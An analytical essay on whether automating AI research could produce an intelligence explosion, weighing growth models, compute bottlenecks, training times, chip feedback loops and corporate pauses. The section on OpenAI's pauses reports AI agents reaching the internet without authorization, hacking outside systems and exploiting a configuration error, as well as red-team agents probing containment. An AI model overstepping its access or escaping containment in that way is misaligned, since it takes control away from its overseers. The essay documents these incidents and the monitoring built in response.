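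A simplified calculation shows why a little automation of chip research could matter so much. Leave out the economic loop, and suppose that better chips immediately give AI researchers more computing power. Progress then accelerates if:

(s × r for software) + (s × r for chips) > 1

Suppose AI does all the software research, where r is 0.8, and 5% of the chip research, where r is 5. Software contributes 0.8 and chips contribute 0.25, for a total of 1.05. Progress would slow down if AI automated only software research, but a little automated chip research brings the total just above the threshold of 1.

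Davidson and colleagues reached a similar result in a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% of research automated in the other sectors, growth reached a singularity, the point at which the equations go to infinity, within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as tasks were automated quickly enough. The simulation shows that software progress might depend little on advances in other fields. It assumes full automation of software research from the start, so it doesn't predict when a singularity would occur.

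Forethought also estimates about a 65% chance that better chip technology alone could sustain acceleration, and about an 80% chance that chip production could. Production has the highest odds, presumably because building a second factory doesn't require a new invention. These hardware loops are the most likely to accelerate but also the slowest to start, because factories take much longer to build than software takes to change.

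### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. The first is the principle that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that it has begun, is not enough, because many things grow quickly for a while and then level off.

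Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 extrapolated the population's hyperbolic growth and reached infinity in 2026. The population this year is a little over 8 billion, and in the United Nations forecast he cites, it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The best reply is that AI can surpass large organizations of experts without sustaining such growth over so many orders of magnitude. Even with r at 0.8, ten fast doublings would multiply the number of AI researchers by about 1,000. The population example is also a weaker objection than it seems. Population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, but a company with more efficient software has a strong incentive to run more copies. Still, Thorstad is right that nobody should extrapolate a hyperbolic curve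 to its end, because an estimate of r based on a few years of data is weak evidence of what r will be after twenty more doublings.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States, compared with less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

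Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues (2020), who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad considers such increases unsustainable and sees no reason why AI research should be an exception.

But r is greater than 1 in this example. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is only 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, close to Eth and Davidson's estimates for hardware. Ideas got much harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if better chips had supplied the additional researchers.

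AI could supply the extra research effort quickly. An 18-fold increase in human effort took four decades, while the number of AI workers that companies can run might grow that much in a year or two. Diminishing returns are a stronger objection for drugs, where research productivity collapsed, so the outcome depends on which field AI research resembles. The estimates for software range from below 1 to about 4, and the most relevant are too close to 1, the threshold between speeding up and dying out, for the historical record to settle the question.

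### Naam's estimate

A newer objection is based on data about AI itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone speed up. Naam, a science fiction author and technology forecaster, still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, similarly expects a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff.

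The gap between a loop that weak and an explosion depends on how much of the research AI is doing. In the simple model, the loop's strength is s × r, and it sustains itself at 1. If the research were fully automated, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would put r at 0.1 to 0.2 too, below every estimate in the table. If AI did only 26% of the research, as Anthropic reported for August, r would be about 0.4 to 0.8. Full automation would then leave the loop 1.3 to 2.6 times too weak to sustain itself. With an r of 5 for chips, automating 5% to 12% of chip research could make up the difference, although new chips would take years to arrive.

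The economics writer Noah Smith summarizes Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). One is that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI went from useless to superhuman in mathematics within a few years. He argues that AI research is similar because in both fields, persistence and knowledge of neighboring fields can uncover many easy improvements, and researchers can check the results. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the tasks AI fails at today. But the comparison is weaker for choosing which expensive experiments to run, because those choices are much harder to check.

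Naam also argues that keeping up the pace requires exponentially more computing power and money. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it has cost more in research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The model already allows for this, because beta is greater than zero in almost every field. Improving chips also took exponentially growing effort, yet their r was about 5. The objection still partly holds, because more efficient AI directly supplies only research labor. It can take the place of additional researchers, but buying more chips for experiments still takes money.

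Naam's last reason is that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. METR did find signs of acceleration in an assessment of Anthropic that it published in November 2026, after Naam's article. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Smith notes that the assessment used unpublished data and Anthropic's own index of capability, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

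If METR is right, this part of Naam's case is out of date, but his conclusion could still be correct. Research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, even if r is well below 1. This speed-up ends when no tasks are left to automate, and it would not be clear until then whether the loop could keep accelerating without further automation. Naam says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he calls for better data.

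### Cheaper workers and smarter ones

The model represents AI progress as gains in efficiency rather than ability, so ten doublings of A turn one AI researcher into about 1,000 researchers of the same ability. Eth and Davidson's imaginary laboratory leaves out improvements in ability. For the real estimates, they count a more capable system as a doubling if it increases AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. This keeps the equation simple, but nobody knows how to convert gains in ability into doublings. Their example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3.5 to hold useful conversations. The training made the system far more useful, but it is unclear how many doublings it should count as.

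Doubling every two years for fifty years gives a 33-million-fold increase, and Thorstad asks in what sense AI could have become 33 million times more intelligent. The same question applies to any forecast that treats doublings of A as doublings of intelligence.

Smarter AI could make the loop stronger than the model predicts. A researcher who can tell which of a hundred ideas will work can skip testing the other 99, while adding researchers of average judgment doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. If this judgment improves along with efficiency, an r estimated from efficiency alone will be too low.

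But additional intelligence might also help less and less. A post from CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, suggests that designing machines may have diminishing returns, as chess does. If the speed of improvement rose only with the logarithm of intelligence, a system a million times more intelligent than the first would improve just twice as fast as one a thousand times more intelligent. Intelligence would then grow only slightly faster than linearly. In the standard model, by contrast, even a fizzle can begin with very fast growth. There is too little evidence to say which model describes machine design better.

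### Whether lambda stays constant

The model also assumes that lambda is the same for a thousand researchers as for a billion. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. There is a limit to how much research effort people or AI systems can use at once. Better tools can raise that limit. For example, a simulator could let engineers test many changes to the factory in parallel.

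Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, distinguishes three possible outcomes if r is otherwise high enough for an explosion:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the explosion happens as in the standard model.
- If it rises faster than the technology itself but more slowly than the supply of researchers, the explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

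AI copies should be easier to coordinate than people, so Trammell expects automation to raise the limit considerably, though probably only once. Their similarity could still hold them back. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who argued with him about it. Developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than a human team of the same size.

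Historical estimates of r can't settle whether self-improvement would speed up or die out, because they come from periods when the number of researchers grew gradually. Automation could multiply that number by thousands within a few years, which has no precedent in the historical record. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the returns to research outside periods of steady growth among the things economists still have to measure.

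Experiments with AI agents could provide some of the missing data. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much they improve it in a fixed time. Lambda would be about 0.6 if ten times as many agents made four times as much progress, and about 0.4 if they made only two and a half times as much. With beta at 0.5, self-improvement would speed up at the first value and slow down at the second.

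A second version of the experiment could estimate beta. Groups of the same size would start from programs that earlier groups had improved, and researchers would record how much longer each further doubling in efficiency took. If the effort per doubling rose steeply after the first few doublings, the current r would poorly predict how far self-improvement could go.

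## Allowing for experiments, training time and chip factories

In the simple growth model, the speed of progress depends only on how many AI researchers there are and how hard ideas have become to find. In practice, AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, must wait for new models to train, and depend on factories for more chips. Each of these could hold back the self-improvement loop, but on very different timescales.

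### How far labor can replace computing power

Suppose an AI company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. Each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. They could plan each experiment far more carefully, but progress would speed up only as far as planning can take the place of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. The usual formula, with equal weights on both inputs, is:

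F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

- K is the computing power for experiments, and L is research labor, human or AI. Both start at 1.
- F is the resulting research effort, which replaces E in the growth model.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows. F therefore cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) when computing power is fixed. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no cap.

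| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No cap |

The caps also depend on the weights. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight instead of half, the cap at 0.8 falls from 16 to about 5.

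Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software alone could produce explosive growth once AI can do all the research:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's weight has to be above 1. With equal weights, r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

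Progress could still speed up a lot if research effort were capped. If the elasticity is 0.8 and lambda is 1, progress could at first be up to 16 times faster, so a year's worth of algorithmic progress could take about three weeks. After that, no number of additional researchers could make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress would slow until the company got more chips.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

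To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies buy far more computing power per employee when its price falls relative to wages, they can presumably use it in place of labor.

Whitfill and Wu first treated computing power itself as the input and estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, a company would use about six times as much computing power per employee if the price halved relative to wages, and computing power would not cap progress.

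But larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its main training runs, which they calculated by dividing its research computing power by its training computing power. This gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

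The estimates differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, while an experiment at the scale of the newest models became more expensive because those models grew so quickly. Wages fell as a share of research costs. When a company spends relatively more on something, it is probably using it to replace something else if the price has fallen, but probably can't do without it if the price has risen.

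Neither estimate is reliable. If computing power were the right input, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the result, yet it reduced σ from 2.58 to about zero. One change in how Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices also lowered the first estimate to 0.89, slightly below the threshold. The estimate based on large experiments has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power for most companies and years. They assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, so the number of large experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

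Later work has not settled the matter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assumed the middle case, an elasticity of 1. They guessed that leading AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power, which gives labor a weight of one-third and cuts the returns to additional AI labor to a third of r. Their central estimates of r for three areas of AI research ran from about 1.2 to 1.9, so the corrected returns are between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold for acceleration.

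*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the evidence and calls it mixed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote it. The review concludes from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they do. It gives another reason why r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips: some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones.

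Some newer growth models still leave out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only how far AI labor can replace human labor and leaves these shortages to later research. Acceleration in such a model is therefore a reason to expect an intelligence explosion only if chips are not the bottleneck.

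### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

Economists have estimated this elasticity for many other kinds of production. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), their estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap progress at 2 to 100 times today's speed. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies a cap of about 5 times today's speed.

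Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. The estimates for other industries mostly describe adding more workers, while AIs doing research would also become smarter. Smarter staff would help research much more than they would help a washing machine factory. A smarter researcher can skip bad ideas, design experiments that answer more questions at once, and stop failing experiments early. In a small survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher.

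Researchers can also make experiments smaller. If they can predict how a method will perform at full scale from a run a thousandth of the size, they can test a thousand methods with the compute needed for one full-scale run. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. It raises the number of useful experiments once, and further growth in the largest models then cancels the gain. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as the models grew.

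More efficient algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If a model of a given ability needs half as much computation to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Skeptics reply that the important experiments are those close to the size of the newest models. They argue that a company couldn't run more of these, because it would use the same efficiency gains to improve its newest models.

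In response, Forethought points out that algorithms kept improving over the previous ten years even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. That number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which progress is proportional to the number of large experiments. It is weaker evidence against a partial bottleneck, because the number of researchers and the total amount of computing power both grew over the same period, and progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

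History also makes a very low elasticity unlikely. Since 2012, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of roughly 100 million, while the number of researchers has grown only by a factor of thousands. If researchers and chips could hardly replace each other, the shortage of researchers should have made most of the added chips useless.

Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. With a thousand times as much labor, the formula gives 10 times the research effort at the bottom of that range and 32 times at the top. With a million times as much labor, the figures are 24 times and 1,000 times. A shortage of chips would therefore matter much more late in an explosion than at the start. But nobody has tested the formula under conditions this far from ordinary. In most of the studies behind the economists' estimates, the ratio of labor to capital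 varied only about twofold.

Allowing for all this, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a large software explosion, meaning that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. This is one researcher's judgment and predates most of the evidence from 2026. A smaller explosion should be more likely because it needs less room before the cap.

### When growth reaches infinity

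Even with plenty of chips, an improved AI system can't help with research until someone has built it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows why this delay matters so much.

In an ordinary growth equation, the speed of improvement depends on the current level of AI, A. Call that speed f(A). The time needed for a small improvement is its size divided by f(A), so the time needed to rise from today's level, A₀, to infinity is the sum of all those small times:

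total time = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity in a finite time. When f(A) is A squared and A starts at 1, the total is 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. When f(A) is A, growth is exponential and the total is infinite.

The function f(A) = A × log A lies between these cases. Growth then becomes faster than any exponential, but A never reaches infinity in a finite time. A would square at equal intervals, rising from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Ord suggests this might happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from one another. The speed of progress could then be proportional to A × log A. The usual growth model can't produce this pattern, because it allows only powers of A. But any further loss from duplicated work or from ideas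 becoming harder to find could bring growth back to exponential or below, so this case would matter little if improvement were continuous.

Real self-improvement happens in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If each round takes three months, only four fit into a year, and each can add only a finite amount. AI's capability therefore can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the gains. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never take less than, say, a day.

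For growth to reach infinity in a finite period, generations have to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into that period. If the first generation takes three months and each takes half as long as the last, all of them together take six months. If they only shrink to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first generation's length, like the doublings in Ord's earlier example, their total length has no limit. If generations shorten fast enough, even adding the same small amount in each one is enough to reach infinity.

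This is why Ord thinks growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity is the more likely kind of explosion. It is also why forecasters should not confuse generation time with doubling time. If AI capability doubled in one three-month generation, quadrupled in the next and grew eightfold in the third, its doubling time would keep falling towards zero while its generation time stayed at three months.

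### What three-month rounds would allow

Ruling out infinity does little to rule out superintelligence. With a fixed three-month round, efficiency would grow as follows:

| Gain in each round | Total gain after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold, the recent pace of effective compute | 10 | 100 |
| Twofold | 16 | 256 |
| Tenfold | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Twofold, then fourfold, eightfold and so on | 1,024 | 69 billion |

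Three months is a realistic estimate for training a leading model. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* includes a comment from Epoch AI that recent large runs, such as Meta's Llama 3, often took up to 90 days. Chan and colleagues give three months or more. The full development cycle takes longer, since researchers also have to choose the design, test it at smaller scale and check the finished model.

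Longer training runs would slow an explosion, and Epoch AI estimates that those of leading language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, which developers would reach in about 2027 on that trend. During a very long run, chips and algorithms improve so much that a competitor can start later and still finish with a better model. According to Epoch AI's *The longest training run*, the best length is probably under three months if developers can't upgrade their hardware during the run. Faster research during an explosion would give developers a reason to shorten their runs, because waiting a few weeks for better algorithms before starting would bring a larger gain.

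They could do so without using more chips if training became more efficient. But a developer that doubles its training efficiency has to choose between an equally good model in half the time and a better model in the same time. Extra chips may not help much either, because some training calculations have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell notes that more chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening each experiment takes other advances, such as faster chips.

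The delay matters most in forecasts of faster progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with no bottlenecks and an average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, automated research would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. In their calculation, the first doubling of efficiency takes four and a half months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The third doubling takes 2.6 months, which is less than a typical training run, and the ninth takes about 15 days. If each three-month round produced one doubling, nine doublings would take 27 months instead of 17. The calculation could still be roughly right if each new model brought several doublings.

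Developers can also improve a finished model without training a new one, such as by fine-tuning it further or giving it better tools. These improvements can take only days, and Epoch AI has estimated that some of them improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. But Ord expects quick improvement loops to run out of gains soon if the rest of the system stays the same. For example, an agent could rewrite its own instructions every few seconds, but the underlying model would limit how much this helped.

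If generation times reach a minimum and each round improves AI by the same proportion, Ord expects growth to speed up while AI takes over more of the research and rounds become shorter, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some upper limit. The steady stage could still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster, it would bring a decade of progress every year without any further acceleration.

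### New chips and new factories

A company short of computing power for experiments can wait for more and better chips, and AI could help to provide them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, each slower than the one before. AI could write better software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chip factories. The loops would probably add to one another in that order:

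| Loops in operation | Work that AI has taken over | Main delay in the newest loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 |
| Software and chip technology | Also research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | About 75% | 10^18 |
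| Software, chip technology and chip production | Also mining, construction and factory work | Years to build new factories | About 90% | 10^23 |

These figures are very rough, as Forethought stresses. The estimate for software, for example, assumes that the first AI system as good as the best human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses while learning. It then adds a guess that software could go on to become 10 million times more efficient than the human brain. The odds also leave out regulation and war.

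Software will probably be automated first because AI companies own the data about their own work and can test most changes on a computer. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists pass on much of the knowledge without writing it down, and many experiments require physical equipment. Automating chip production also requires robots that can do a wide range of manual work, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

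A failed software explosion could therefore lead to a slower one based on hardware. Suppose that AI takes over software research and makes it 16 times more productive, but a shortage of chips prevents any further gain. In the formula above, doubling the computing power doubles the cap. If AI-designed chips provide the extra computing power, the automated researchers can speed up again, including in their work on the next generation of chips.

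The second explosion could take years to become noticeable. At the recent pace, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles roughly every 20 months. If AI cut this to 10 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the last, five doublings, or a 32-fold improvement, would still take nearly three and a half years. A software loop with three-month rounds would complete 13 rounds in the same period.

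Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible. In one, software and chip research never accelerate on their own, and growth begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 before factories built by robots make it extremely fast. In another, software improves about a thousandfold and slows down, and hardware later becomes the main source of progress. In the third, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips so much that progress never visibly slows. The first two have received less attention, but they would give governments and companies far more time to respond.

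Building at a larger scale also takes longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year between planning and completion. OpenAI's computing equipment was worth more than $15 billion at the time, and at its recent rate of growth would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. AI would have to shorten construction considerably just to offset this delay.

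Factories might eventually multiply quickly. If robots could do all the work of making robots and factories, twice as many robots could build twice as many in the same time, so production would grow exponentially unless raw materials became much harder to extract. Better robot designs would shorten the doubling time. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double in number within days, so physics allows even complex information-processing machinery like their brains to be copied that fast. But a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and nobody knows how to build a chip factory that copies itself, so the comparison shows what may eventually be possible but is little help in predicting the first ten years.

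### Experiments in the physical world

Physical delays would also limit what AI could achieve outside computing. Suppose developing a drug takes two years to choose and design the molecule, then eight years of laboratory work and trials. An AI system that did the design instantly would shorten the project by only a fifth. But it could also choose better molecules, so that each successful drug required fewer trials. If AI raised the share of candidates that succeed in trials from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, although each drug would still need eight years of laboratory work and trials.

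The gain will vary from field to field. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models it using the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are in the remaining work. The same AI system could therefore produce very different gains in software and cancer treatment.

This makes it possible for AI to improve quickly at AI research while gaining much less elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the abilities that matter for AI research "narrow" and those that matter for the wider economy "broad", and warns that progress might accelerate only in the narrow ones. In the DeepMind contest, physical delays don't generally favor the human experts, who also have to wait for experiments. But if the AI system gets only one year and the experts get ten, the AI could lose on problems where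 the necessary experiments take more than a year, even if it is the better scientist.

### Finding out which limit binds

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures the loop's overall strength by how much more productive AI research becomes with each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its rough calculation, the loop can sustain acceleration if the gain is at least 15% per point. Since companies introduced coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point, and there are signs that it is rising. If it stopped rising while AI took over more of the work, something would be holding the loop back, but identifying the cause would require other evidence.

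Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how much computing power matters for AI research by giving researchers different computing budgets at random and comparing how many improvements they find. If teams with a tenth of the usual budget found nearly as many, and their methods also worked in the largest training runs, a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop a software explosion early. Checking the second condition requires a full-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford.

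Company accounts would provide indirect evidence of whether AI labor can replace experiments. If it can, a company should spend a growing share of its research budget on running AI researchers as they get cheaper. If experiments are the bottleneck, that share should shrink even as the number of AI researchers rises, because the company gains more by spending the money on experiments.

Ord proposes that leading companies report their generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, to show whether training time is the limit. If each new model brought a larger improvement than the last but models still arrived about three months apart, shortening training would speed up progress more than adding researchers would. Growth figures alone can wrongly suggest that an ability is heading for infinity. An ability that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one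 after would never become infinite if the pattern continued.

The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's task length could reach infinity if an AI system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even though that system might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with original ideas.

The hardware figures to watch are the time from a finished chip design to large-scale production and the time needed to build a factory. If software progress slowed but both times fell sharply, the slower kind of explosion might be starting. If they stayed the same while AI designed better and better chips, manufacturing would be the limit. The clearest sign that physical experiments were limiting progress would be AI making discoveries faster and faster in mathematics and software while the number of new drugs and materials that pass their tests each year barely changed.

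## Allowing for a deliberate slowdown

The estimates so far describe what would happen if AI companies kept improving their systems as fast as their chips, money and ideas allowed. Such technical forecasts would not hold if someone with the power to slow AI research chose to do so, as OpenAI did twice in 2026.

Growth rates can't predict a decision, but a forecaster can break it into smaller questions, most of which have some evidence behind them:

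1. What would set off a slowdown, and how likely is that?
2. Would the company or government then act?
3. Would the slowdown cover research, or only the release of finished models?
4. How long would it last, and would rivals keep going?

Companies' safety policies help with the first question because they commonly include conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, so it is the only one of the two thresholds likely to slow research.

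OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Both of OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong.

### OpenAI's two pauses

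The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents inside OpenAI had reached the internet without authorization, Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*. On August 7, OpenAI also determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes what the company stopped:

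- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs.
- It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work separately. A significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting in mid-August.

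This slowed capability research, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays". OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, when Siddiqui (2026) published *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, so any delay to the model's release was short. Anthropic argued that it didn't need a similar pause because its guardrails already prevented behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

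The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, also stopped using its most advanced models internally. This affected the self-improvement loop more directly than the August pause did, because OpenAI's researchers lost their best AI assistants. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their isolated environments, and it fixed the flaws they found.

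OpenAI has since made stopping easier. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online, and the company can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A company may be more willing to halt a job if it can do so without shutting down everything else.

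The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all AI progress had stopped for that long, effective compute would now be about 15% lower, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be about one point lower. The actual effect on the field must have been smaller, because other companies kept working and OpenAI stopped only part of its research, although it delayed its largest run by more than two weeks.

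Running the new safeguards also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to what the monitored models use. Even if this applied to all of a company's computing, the same chips would do only about 17% less work. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, that is a one-time delay of about a month.

### The White House accord and the doubts of November

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The commitments are voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, although President Trump called them "morally binding". The one-page document asks the companies to set up four layers of checks, some carried out by outsiders or at board level. Basu summarizes the terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves,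 so the accord has not slowed research or release.

The accord may still make a later slowdown easier. Its vague mention of future "laws or regulations" leaves room for stricter federal rules. Outside evaluators could also give the government earlier warning of a problem, but they can't stop a training run unless someone gives them that power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

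In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security, which would also have slowed capability research, but Mills doesn't say how long the delay lasted.

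The employees' doubts have therefore put more pressure on companies to limit releases than to slow research. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies, where the self-improvement loop would continue out of public view. Withholding a model could even speed up the loop. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between users and research in 2025, so at the extreme it could have doubled its research computing by serving no customers, though it would have lost most of its income. Progress would then appear to stall on public benchmarks while it accelerated inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

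### Proposals to limit research automation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues, makes the most detailed recent case for preparing a slowdown. More than 20 researchers wrote it in a personal capacity, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz.

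Their argument begins with the fact that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. Once AI reached expert level, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, who would help build better successors. Stan reports that, by some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The review does not treat an explosion as certain, and Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists its reasons for doubt, including limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

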